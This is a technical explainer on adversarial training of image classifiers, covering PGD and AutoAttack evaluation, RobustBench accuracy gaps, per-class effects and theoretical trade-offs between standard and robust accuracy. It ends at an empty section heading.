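# The accuracy cost of adversarially robust training, and whether standard test accuracy is the right target

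## Standard accuracy, adversarial examples and robust training

Adversarial training trains image classifiers so that small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture do not change the label they give it. Classifiers trained this way usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures than classifiers trained without it, and researchers disagree about how to interpret the lower accuracy. Some think robustness requires giving up some real competence. Others think part of the lost accuracy came from signals in the test pictures that no person would use, so the loss matters less than it appears to.

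### How a classifier gets its score

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, and the class with the highest score is its answer. For each labelled picture used in training, a loss function turns the scores into a single number, which is low when the correct class has a high probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. For each batch of pictures, the training program calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly.

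A large enough network can memorise its training images, so developers test it on images they held back. Standard accuracy, also called clean accuracy, is the share of these unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. The test images usually come from the same source as the training images, which limits what developers can learn from the score. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. The network did well on new images with the same layout but failed when the shapes swapped corners, because it had learned to use position. The standard test could not reveal this because its images had the same layout as the training images.

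Three collections of pictures carry most of the research:

- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, sets aside 10,000 of them for testing.
- CIFAR-100 is its harder sibling, with 100 classes and again 50,000 training images, according to a library catalogue entry, TIB's *CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100* (2024).
- ImageNet, in the version everyone uses, has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its organisers never released the labels of the official test set, as *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) recounts, so researchers commonly report accuracy on the 50,000 "validation" images instead.

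### Adversarial examples and the budget

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a change too faint to see to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, a strong ImageNet classifier of the time, now labelled it a gibbon. A picture altered in this way is an adversarial example. Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, reuses the machinery of training. Training asks how the loss changes with each weight; the attack asks how it changes with each pixel value, and then moves every value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

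$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. Shifting one value in this way has almost no effect, but a CIFAR image has 3,072 values (three colours for each of 1,024 pixels), and the small effects add up because they all act in the same direction.

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm measures the size of a change to an image by the largest shift in any single value. The perturbation budget, also written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under this measure. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 250 may fall to 242 but rise only to 255, because the result must still be a valid image. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once,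 each by up to eight levels.

The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is common for CIFAR-10, lets an attacker move a single value by half its range or every value by about 2.3 levels. Shifting every value by eight levels would give an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over that budget.

Every budget assumes that the correct label does not change within the permitted range. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, say that the field chooses its thresholds with this assumption in mind. The assumption fails for large budgets. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may move every value by more than half its range can turn any picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can tell the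 pictures apart. These norms also do not cover every harmless change. A slightly rotated picture of a cat still shows a cat, but many of its pixel values can differ from the original by far more than 8/255.

### The two losses

Standard training looks for weights that make the expected loss on ordinary pictures small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

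The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over pictures and labels from the source 𝒟; in practice the training set stands in for it. Adversarial training puts a worst case inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each image, the inner maximization finds the change δ within the budget that raises the loss the most, keeping the label y fixed. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on these changed images.

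No formula gives the inner maximum for a deep network, so the training program searches for it by projected gradient descent, or PGD (the search in fact climbs the loss; the name comes from general optimisation). Each step applies the sign rule above with a small step size α, then projects, meaning that it pulls back any value that has left the budget:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

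For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of eight levels and seven steps of two levels each, starting from a random point within the budget. For example, a pixel with a value of 120 might start at 123. If brightening it raises the loss, its value goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which is over the limit, so the projection sets it back to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign, which can happen because the program recomputes the gradient at every step and the other 3,071 values have also moved. After the seventh step, the program adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture with its original label. The search starts again each time the picture is reused, because the weights have changed. Each weight update therefore needs eight gradient computations, seven for the search and one for the weights, while standard training needs one.

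Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies updating on the attacked picture: for smooth functions, the gradient at the inner maximum can be used to descend on the whole min-max problem. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and seven steps find only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues observed that the adversarial loss fell steadily anyway. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that much worse attacks, if they exist, are hard to find by following gradients. At this perturbation budget, networks trained against the one-step method, which takes less computation, overfitted to its narrow range of altered pictures and had no robustness to PGD.

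Adversarial training pushes a model towards invariance because a low adversarial loss requires a high probability for the correct class at the worst point within the budget, and hence at every point within it. Suppose that a faint pattern, three pixel levels strong, tends to occur in pictures of cats. Standard training puts weight on the pattern because it helps to identify cats. In adversarial training, the search reverses the pattern in these pictures, so the same weight now favours the wrong answer and the update shrinks it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, add that people presumably ignore such changes too, and infer that robust models should come closer to human vision. The loss itself, however, does not guarantee a resemblance to human vision or invariance to changes outside the budget.

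In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, though one might have hoped that a sensible invariance would also help on ordinary test images.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper estimate

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after the worst change within the budget. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no efficient general method is known. Researchers therefore attack the model and count the images it still labels correctly. A better attack might succeed on more images, so this count can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it. For example, the robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% against seven PGD steps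 and 45.8% against twenty. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer on a given image. Counting only the images with such a proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, often a very pessimistic one.

PGD can also fail to find adversarial examples for reasons unrelated to a model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant doesn't change its predictions, but it pushes the probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to search in, so the model appears robust even if it isn't.

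Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones:

1. PGD with a self-adjusting step size, on cross-entropy.
2. The same search on a loss made from a ratio of score differences, which rescaling cannot flatten.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points.

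This matters for the accuracy cost as much as for security. One of those CIFAR-10 models had seemed to combine 92.82% standard accuracy with 66.9% robust accuracy, which would have meant that robustness required little loss of standard accuracy. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 26.93%. The less accurate model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% robust accuracy. A weak attack makes the trade-off look milder than it is, because models that kept their standard accuracy by never becoming very robust can look robust.

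RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up, ranks models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack and lists standard accuracy beside it. It fixes the perturbation budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for the CIFAR datasets, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The maintainers exclude models with mostly zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at prediction time, because these designs often defeat standard attacks without making the classifier more robust.

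Reported robust accuracy can be too high even for models admitted to the leaderboard. One model's paper reported 52.4%, but AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and Square Attack with thirty restarts lowered it to 7.40%. The leaderboard now flags any model on which Square Attack still breaks a noticeable number of images after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and Hein themselves call AutoAttack a minimal test. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models across four RobustBench tracks, the newest from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% measured robust accuracy, which is an upper bound because a stronger attack could lower it.

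### Shortcuts and non-robust features

The argument over the lost accuracy depends on what kind of signal that accuracy came from, and the literature has two notions of signal that are easy to confuse.

A shortcut is a signal that predicts the label in the training and test data but is not what the task was meant to measure. In a standard example from Geirhos and colleagues, most photographs of cows show grass, so a classifier can score well by detecting grass but then miss a cow on a beach. Classifiers commonly rely on shortcuts. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that models classify accurately from backgrounds alone and make errors when an object appears against a background from another class.

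A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary images but that a change within the budget can reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered training images imperceptibly until a standard model assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled each image with that class. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a new model trained on it did well on the normal, correctly labelled test set. The imperceptible changes must therefore have carried information that also predicts the labels of real images.

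A classifier that recognizes cows by the meadow behind them is using a shortcut that a small pixel change cannot remove. Turning green grass into pale sand requires shifting many pixel values by dozens of levels, several times what a budget of 8/255 allows, so a classifier adversarially trained at that budget can still rely on grass. A non-robust feature, meanwhile, may be a genuine property of the object. Imagine two species of bird that differ only in faint barring on the feathers. If the contrast is below the budget, an attacker can erase or reverse the barring, so a robust model has to do without it, although a birdwatcher with a good lens would correctly use it. Shortcuts and non-robust features do overlap. Geirhos and colleagues count nearly invisible high-frequency patterns among the shortcuts.

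Measurement can show how much robust training lowers standard accuracy, but the answer depends on which standard model serves as the comparison. Whether the lost accuracy was worth having is a separate question. Accuracy figures alone cannot settle it, because a lost point may have come from feather markings or from an accident of how someone collected the pictures.

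## How much accuracy robust models lose on standard test sets

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's standard and robust accuracy, but seldom how accurate the same network would be without it. Bunzel looked for that number for all 186 models on the four RobustBench tracks. The accuracy gap is the robust model's standard accuracy minus that of a chosen standard model, in percentage points. The table gives the average gap on each track for two choices of standard model, along with the scores of the model with the highest robust accuracy.

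| Track | Robust models | Mean gap to best standard model | Mean gap to matched architecture | Most robust model: standard / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | 75.1% / 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | 78.8% / 62.1% |

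The averages include some old and weak models, one of which is 54.8 points below the best standard model on CIFAR-10. The ten most robust models on each track trail the best standard model by an average of 5.9 and 5.7 points on the two CIFAR-10 tracks, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. The smallest gap on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track is 4.3 points, achieved by a system that mixes a robust classifier with a standard one.

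All four models in the last column use MeanSparse, which is added to a robust network after training and suppresses small fluctuations inside it. On CIFAR-100, an attack that works around MeanSparse lowers the robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%. RobustBench therefore ranks the model second, behind one with 75.22% standard and 42.66% robust accuracy. The other three robust scores could be too high for the same reason.

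### Which standard model to compare with

Someone who could deploy any classifier should compare a robust model with the best standard model to see how much accuracy they would lose by choosing the robust one. This comparison is a poor measure of how adversarial training affects accuracy, because the two models may also differ in architecture, size and training data.

Bunzel compared robust models with the best scores on Papers with Code, a website that collected published results, and also with the median score there. For the same thirty robust models on ImageNet, using the median nearly halves the gap, from 17.9 points to 9.5. But that median depends mostly on who submitted results, because the site's 105 ImageNet entries range from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the low end includes models trained with only a few labelled examples per class. Comparing each robust model with the best standard model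 of its own year leaves the gap to the best score almost unchanged, since standard models had already reached 99.37% on CIFAR-10 by 2019 and 91.0% on ImageNet by 2022.

Comparing models with the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. Ideally, one team would train the same network on the same data twice, with attacks and without. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal came close to this in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022). A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. They trained three sizes of one such model on ImageNet both with and without attacks. Without attacks, the models reached standard accuracies of 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7%. They estimated that adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by about ten points, a little more than the 8.5 in the table.

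### Problems with the matched figures

Of the 184 robust models with a matched architecture, 94 are matched only to a proxy, a related network with a published standard accuracy. The WideResNet-70-16 (the numbers give depth and width) is popular in this field but has no published standard accuracy, so Bunzel substitutes the 95.34% that a WideResNet-40-8 scores on CIFAR-10. This reference is probably too low, because the shallower WideResNet-28-10 scores 96.0%. The most robust model on the ℓ2 track is 0.17 points more accurate than this reference, whereas the nine robust models on that track with exact matches are all at least 0.84 points less accurate than their standard counterparts.

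On CIFAR-100, the same proxy seems to have caused an error in the opposite direction. Bunzel places the most robust model, with 75.13% standard accuracy, 20.21 points below its match. That implies a reference of 95.34%, which is the WideResNet-40-8's score on CIFAR-10, a much easier test. A WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The largest matched gap on the track, 34.48 points, leads back to the same number, because RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 with 60.86%. The mean of −17.5 is therefore too large. The exact matches give a better estimate:

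- −7.9 points on CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ (41 models)
- −4.0 on CIFAR-10 ℓ2 (9 models)
- −14.0 on CIFAR-100 (10 models)
- −8.5 on ImageNet (all 30 models)

Robust and standard models with exactly the same architecture still differ in training. For ImageNet, Bunzel uses standard networks from a public library, trained with their original recipes, although the library also offers versions trained with improved recipes. On the CIFAR ℓ∞ tracks, about a quarter of the robust models were trained with additional data. Both differences favour the robust models, so adversarial training may lower standard accuracy by somewhat more than the matched gaps.

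Training data can have a very large effect on standard accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained one network on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images generated by a diffusion model. Its standard accuracy was 77.2% with real images only and 94.4% with nine generated images for every real one. The architecture and budget were the same in both cases, and the 17.2-point difference is more than twice the average matched gap.

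The 91.0% ImageNet reference has a different problem, which is that it almost certainly comes from a model trained on extra data. Bunzel's tables list the model, CoCa, among those that used none, but the CoCa paper is subtitled *Contrastive Captioners are Image-Text Foundation Models*. Such models learn from large collections of captioned images, and ImageNet has class labels instead of captions. The filter for extra data relies on a flag in the Papers with Code listings and seems to exclude very little, since the median of the ten best ImageNet results is 89.85% with or without it. The 17.9-point gap therefore compares robust models, 29 of 30 of which trained on ImageNet alone, with a standard model trained on much more data.

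Some of the study's figure captions also conflict with its tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest standard accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, but the tables give a *mean* of 87.5%. The tables are more reliable, since their CIFAR-100 entries match the leaderboard.

### Newer and larger robust models

RobustBench lists no CIFAR-100 model newer than those in Bunzel's study, but better models have appeared elsewhere. At a 2025 conference, Wu and colleagues presented a vision transformer with 302 million weights, trained on CIFAR images and 50 million generated images.

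For ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues trained a transformer with a billion weights on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned web images (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024). A frozen text model turned each caption into a list of numbers, and the image network learned to produce a similar list for the attacked image. Full-strength adversarial training at this scale would have taken about twenty times as much computation, so most of the training used images only 84 pixels on a side and two attack steps. A much shorter final stage used larger images and three steps.

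The next table compares these models with the leaders in Bunzel's study. Both gaps are relative to the best standard model on each dataset, whose accuracy is 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

| Track | Gap of the leader in Bunzel's study | Newer or larger model: standard / robust accuracy | Its gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −5.9 | 95.8% / 75.0% | −3.7 |
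| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | −4.0 | 97.0% / 86.1% | −2.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −21.0 | 82.5% / 44.1% | −13.6 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | −12.2 | 83.9% / 71.0% | −7.1 |

So the gap has shrunk by more than a third on every track, while robust accuracy has stayed within about a point of the earlier leaders on the CIFAR tracks and risen nine points on ImageNet. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, have since raised robust accuracy on ImageNet slightly further, to 71.54%.

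It is less clear that adversarial training itself now sacrifices less accuracy. Larger networks and more data help standard models too, and neither team's results include a standard model trained on the same images. Wang and colleagues did separate some of the effects for robust models. When they replaced ImageNet's 1.2 million training images with a collection of 13 million, while keeping the total number of samples processed during training fixed, the standard accuracy of one network rose from 74.8% to 75.8%. With 400 million captioned images and much longer training, it reached 80.5%. Much of the older robust models' deficit on ImageNet was therefore avoidable with more data and computation, but these runs don't show how much more accurate a standard model would have been with the same resources.

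According to *Rethinking RobustBench*, generated training images resemble the CIFAR test images more closely than the original training images do. Training on only the 1% of generated images most similar to the test images can give about as much robustness as training on all of them. If so, part of the recent progress on CIFAR may come from training data that is closer to this particular test set, and the gain might not carry over to other images of the same classes.

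Robust models fall less short on standard accuracy than on robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, contrast the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to 100%, with a best robust accuracy that barely exceeds 70%. A robust model that nearly matches standard models on ordinary images still fails on about a quarter of attacked ones.

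### Budget, norm and dataset

Models in the ℓ2 track lose the least standard accuracy on average, but the ℓ∞ track contains different models, so the averages are not a clean comparison of the two norms. Wu and colleagues allow a better comparison because they trained the same networks for both. After equally long training, their smaller transformer reached 96.5% standard accuracy with the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 94.4%, about two points lower, with the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

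The leaderboard fixes one budget per track, which makes it harder to see how the accuracy loss grows with the budget. With a very small budget, adversarial training can even raise standard accuracy. In *RobustART* (2021), a large comparison of network designs and training methods on ImageNet, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255, an eighth of the leaderboard's, raised the standard accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks, the older design that slides small filters across the image. The benefit seems to depend on the rest of the training recipe, because heavily altered training images (cropped, blended, recoloured) may already be as much as a transformer can fit.

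The ℓ∞ budget is the same for CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and so a tenth as many training images for each. Wu and colleagues list robust WideResNet-28-10 models, trained with generated images, that have standard accuracies of 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and 72.6% on CIFAR-100. The standard scores for that architecture are 96.0% and 80.75%, so the gaps are 3.6 and 8.2 points.

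Adversarial training raises the error rate from 4.0% to 7.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.3% to 27.4% on CIFAR-100. The increase in percentage points is more than twice as large on CIFAR-100, but the relative increase is smaller, about 40% compared with about 90%, because the standard model already makes many more mistakes on CIFAR-100. The number of classes doesn't determine the accuracy loss by itself. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a smaller matched gap than CIFAR-100, though it also has half the perturbation budget, larger images and far more training data.

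Developers can also choose different balances between standard and robust accuracy at a fixed budget. Wu and colleagues used a training method called TRADES, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for predictions that change under attack. A weight, β, sets the size of the penalty. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered standard accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy barely changed, staying between 70.7% and 71.3%. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard lists two versions of another method on the same architecture. One has 70.3% standard and 27.2% robust accuracy; the other has almost ten points less standard accuracy and about two points more robust accuracy.

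### Which classes lose the most

The average loss of accuracy can hide much larger losses in particular classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu et al., 2020) reports CIFAR-10 error rates by class. With standard training, every class had an error rate within about five points of 7%. After adversarial training at 8/255, the average error rate was 15.5%, but the model got 32.8% of cats wrong and only 6.1% of cars. Standard accuracy therefore fell by at least twenty points for cats and at most about four for cars. The larger loss on cats did not bring greater robustness, since under attack the model got 82.4% of cats wrong, compared with 34.3% of cars.

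Later, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz et al., 2020) also found differences between classes, in every dataset, architecture and training schedule it tested, and adversarial training seemed to make them worse. Giving the weaker classes more weight in the loss lowered overall accuracy or robustness. *GF-Score* (2026) lists half a dozen other training methods that aim to even out robustness between classes, and cites differences in robust accuracy of more than 30 points.

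These per-class figures for standard accuracy come from models that are fairly weak by current standards. The best transformer of Wu and colleagues mislabels only 4.2% of CIFAR-10 test images. If it still mislabeled 32.8% of cats, cats would account for more than three-quarters of its mistakes. That is possible but unlikely, and the spread between classes has probably narrowed along with the average gap. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where robust models still make many more mistakes, the differences between classes could be much larger.

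Benz and colleagues attribute part of the imbalance to similarities between classes such as cats and dogs, which share many visual features. They also report that the imbalance had little to do with whether features were robust or non-robust. This result concerns differences between classes, so it does not rule out a role for non-robust features in the average loss of accuracy.

Accuracy scores count every mistake equally, so they can't show why a robust model got a particular image wrong. If it labels a cat as a dog and a standard model gets the same image right, adversarial training may have removed a signal that the standard model relied on, or the robust model might have learned to recognise this cat robustly with more examples.

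## Theory: when a robust classifier must be less accurate

In some classification tasks, every robust classifier is less accurate than the best standard one, and no amount of training data or computation changes this. Tsipras and colleagues constructed such a task and proved a limit on how accurate and robust a classifier for it can be at once. Much of the later theory bears on whether classifying photographs resembles this task.

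### A task with an unavoidable trade-off

The task has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, or features, which play the part of pixels. The first is a strong feature that equals the label y with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. The others are weak features, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is only slightly shifted towards the label:

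$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

Suppose that p is 0.95, η is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. One that uses a single weak feature is right about 51% of the time, because a shift of 0.03 is small compared with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. But averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01 and leaves the shift at 0.03. The average has the wrong sign only when the noise is more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so this classifier is right about 99.9% of the time. Averaging gives over 99% standard accuracy whenever η is at least 3/√d.

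An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, here 0.06, can subtract 0.06 from every weak feature when the label is +1 and add 0.06 when it is −1, which moves each weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy. This makes the averaging classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, because its value is +1 or −1 and a change of 0.06 is too small.

No classifier can reliably detect the attack and correct for it, because the attacked weak features have exactly the same distribution as the natural weak features of the other class. The only usable information in an input is which class the strong feature points to and which class the weak features seem to come from. The table shows the correct answer in each case when p is 0.95.

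| | Natural inputs | Attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak features point to the same class | 95% of inputs; the label is that class | 5% of inputs; the label is the other class |
| They point to different classes | 5% of inputs; the weak features are right | 95% of inputs; the strong feature is right |

When the features conflict, a classifier has to side with the strong feature to be right under attack, and that same answer is wrong on a natural input that looks identical. Suppose it sides with the strong feature on a share s of the conflicting inputs. It gains ps in robust accuracy and adds (1 − p)s to its standard error. It could also go against both features on a share t of the inputs where they agree, which gains (1 − p)t in robust accuracy and adds pt to the standard error. Together:

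$$\text{robust accuracy} = ps + (1-p)t, \qquad \text{standard error} = (1-p)s + pt$$

The first option has the better exchange rate, since p is at least one half. Each point of standard error therefore buys at most p/(1 − p) points of robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{standard error}$$

A stronger attack could only lower robust accuracy, so the bound still holds. With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

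The Bayes classifier picks the more probable label for every input based on the true data distribution, so no classifier has higher standard accuracy. In this example it relies on the weak features and uses the strong one only when their average is close to zero. It is right about 99.95% of the time on natural inputs and less than 1% of the time on attacked ones. More data would bring a standard classifier closer to this optimum but would not make it robust. For a slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier trained on the ordinary loss has standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives p for both.

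The trade-off depends on the budget being large compared with η. If η were 0.1 and the budget 0.05, the attacker could only halve the shift. The average of 10,000 features would still be centered five standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the averaging classifier would be both accurate and robust.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. The adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the budget. When the researchers trained standard classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels and then added less correlated ones, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. This result is weak evidence about deep networks trained on photographs,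 because a deep network doesn't treat each pixel as a separate feature the way a linear classifier does.

### Milder trade-offs

The argument works for any task in which an attacker can make inputs from different classes look alike. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) note in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* that if the attacker can turn two inputs with different labels into the same third input, a classifier can get at most one of them right. If m is the largest share of each class that can be paired in this way, the lowest error any classifier can achieve under attack is m/2. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derives similar limits, which depend on the geometry of the two classes and apply to every classifier.

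Bhagoji and colleagues worked out the case in which both classes are normally distributed with opposite means. A linear classifier is optimal even under attack, but the best one depends on the attack budget. If the features are independent and equally noisy, the Bayes classifier weights each feature by its mean. The best classifier against an ℓ∞ budget of ε first shrinks every mean toward zero by ε, and ignores any feature whose mean was within ε of zero.

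Take one strong feature with mean 1 and a hundred weak ones with mean 0.1, all with a standard deviation of 1. Their formula then gives these accuracies:

| Budget | Best robust classifier: standard accuracy | Best robust classifier: robust accuracy | Bayes classifier: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.01 | 92.1% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 0.05 | 91.2% | 85.8% | 84.7% |
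| 0.1 | 84.1% | 81.6% | 73.8% |

At a budget of 0.01, robustness lowers standard accuracy by about 0.02 points. At 0.1 the drop is eight points, because the hundred weak features have become useless. Even then, the Bayes classifier's accuracy doesn't collapse under attack the way it does in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. A trade-off inherent in the data can therefore be small.

The attacker's norm matters as well. Suppose that the noise is the same in every direction and the budget limits the ℓ2 length of the change. According to formulas in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), if the classes are equally common and the budget is smaller than the distance from each mean to the midpoint, the Bayes classifier and the best robust classifier are identical, so there is no trade-off. If one class is rarer, the best robust classifier requires more evidence than the Bayes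 classifier to predict that class. With a rare class making up a tenth of the inputs, means at distance 1 from the midpoint and a budget of 0.5, overall standard accuracy falls only from 93.0% to 91.1%, but accuracy on the rare class falls from 46% to 12%.

Collecting more data doesn't remove these trade-offs, because the formulas already assume full knowledge of the distribution. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends this result to models that learn a new task from labelled examples in their input. Their loss of standard accuracy persists even with infinitely many training tasks and examples per task.

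### Classifiers that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, argues that an accurate and robust classifier for photographs exists, because people seem to classify them robustly. Nakkiran's proposed explanation for the lost accuracy is that such a classifier is more complex than the ones researchers train.

In Nakkiran's first example, each of n features equals the label with probability 0.51 and has the opposite sign otherwise. The simple classifiers are the linear ones, which add up weighted features and check the sign of the total. With 100,000 features, the plain sum is on average 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign is almost always right. But a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker shift the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier fails on at least some fixed share of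 attacked inputs, however many features there are. For linear classifiers that simply add up a chosen subset of the features, there is also a trade-off:

$$\text{error under attack} + (\text{standard error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

where γ is a positive constant. As the standard error approaches zero, the error under attack approaches 100%. A slightly more complex classifier escapes this completely. It rounds every feature to +1 or −1 before adding them up, which undoes the attack.

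Rounding works because the features take only two values and the attacker can't cross the gap between them. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model vary continuously, so they have no fixed values to round to. Pixel values are closer to the continuous case, because a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move a pixel by several levels.

The second example rules out such easy repairs. An input consists of a string of random bits and one extra number, and the label is a complicated function of the bits. The extra number also indicates the label, but the signal is so small that a change within the budget can erase it. A standard classifier reads the extra number and is always right. A robust one has to compute the function from the bits, and for some functions this takes time exponential in the number of bits. Nakkiran acknowledges that functions this hard are unlikely to occur in nature,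 but suggests that a function too hard for networks of a certain size would be enough. Photographs could be like this if fine texture reveals the class and a robust classifier has to work out the object's shape instead.

If this theory is right, larger networks should be able to have both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy. Nakkiran cites Mądry and colleagues' finding that greater capacity makes networks more robust, up to a point. The accuracy gap has also shrunk as robust models have grown, although their training data grew at the same time.

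Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out a weakness in the appeal to human vision. People are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. Human vision therefore suggests that a fairly accurate robust classifier exists, but it doesn't show that one could match the best standard model on the same test set. The dispute is about those last few percentage points of accuracy.

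### How far apart the classes are

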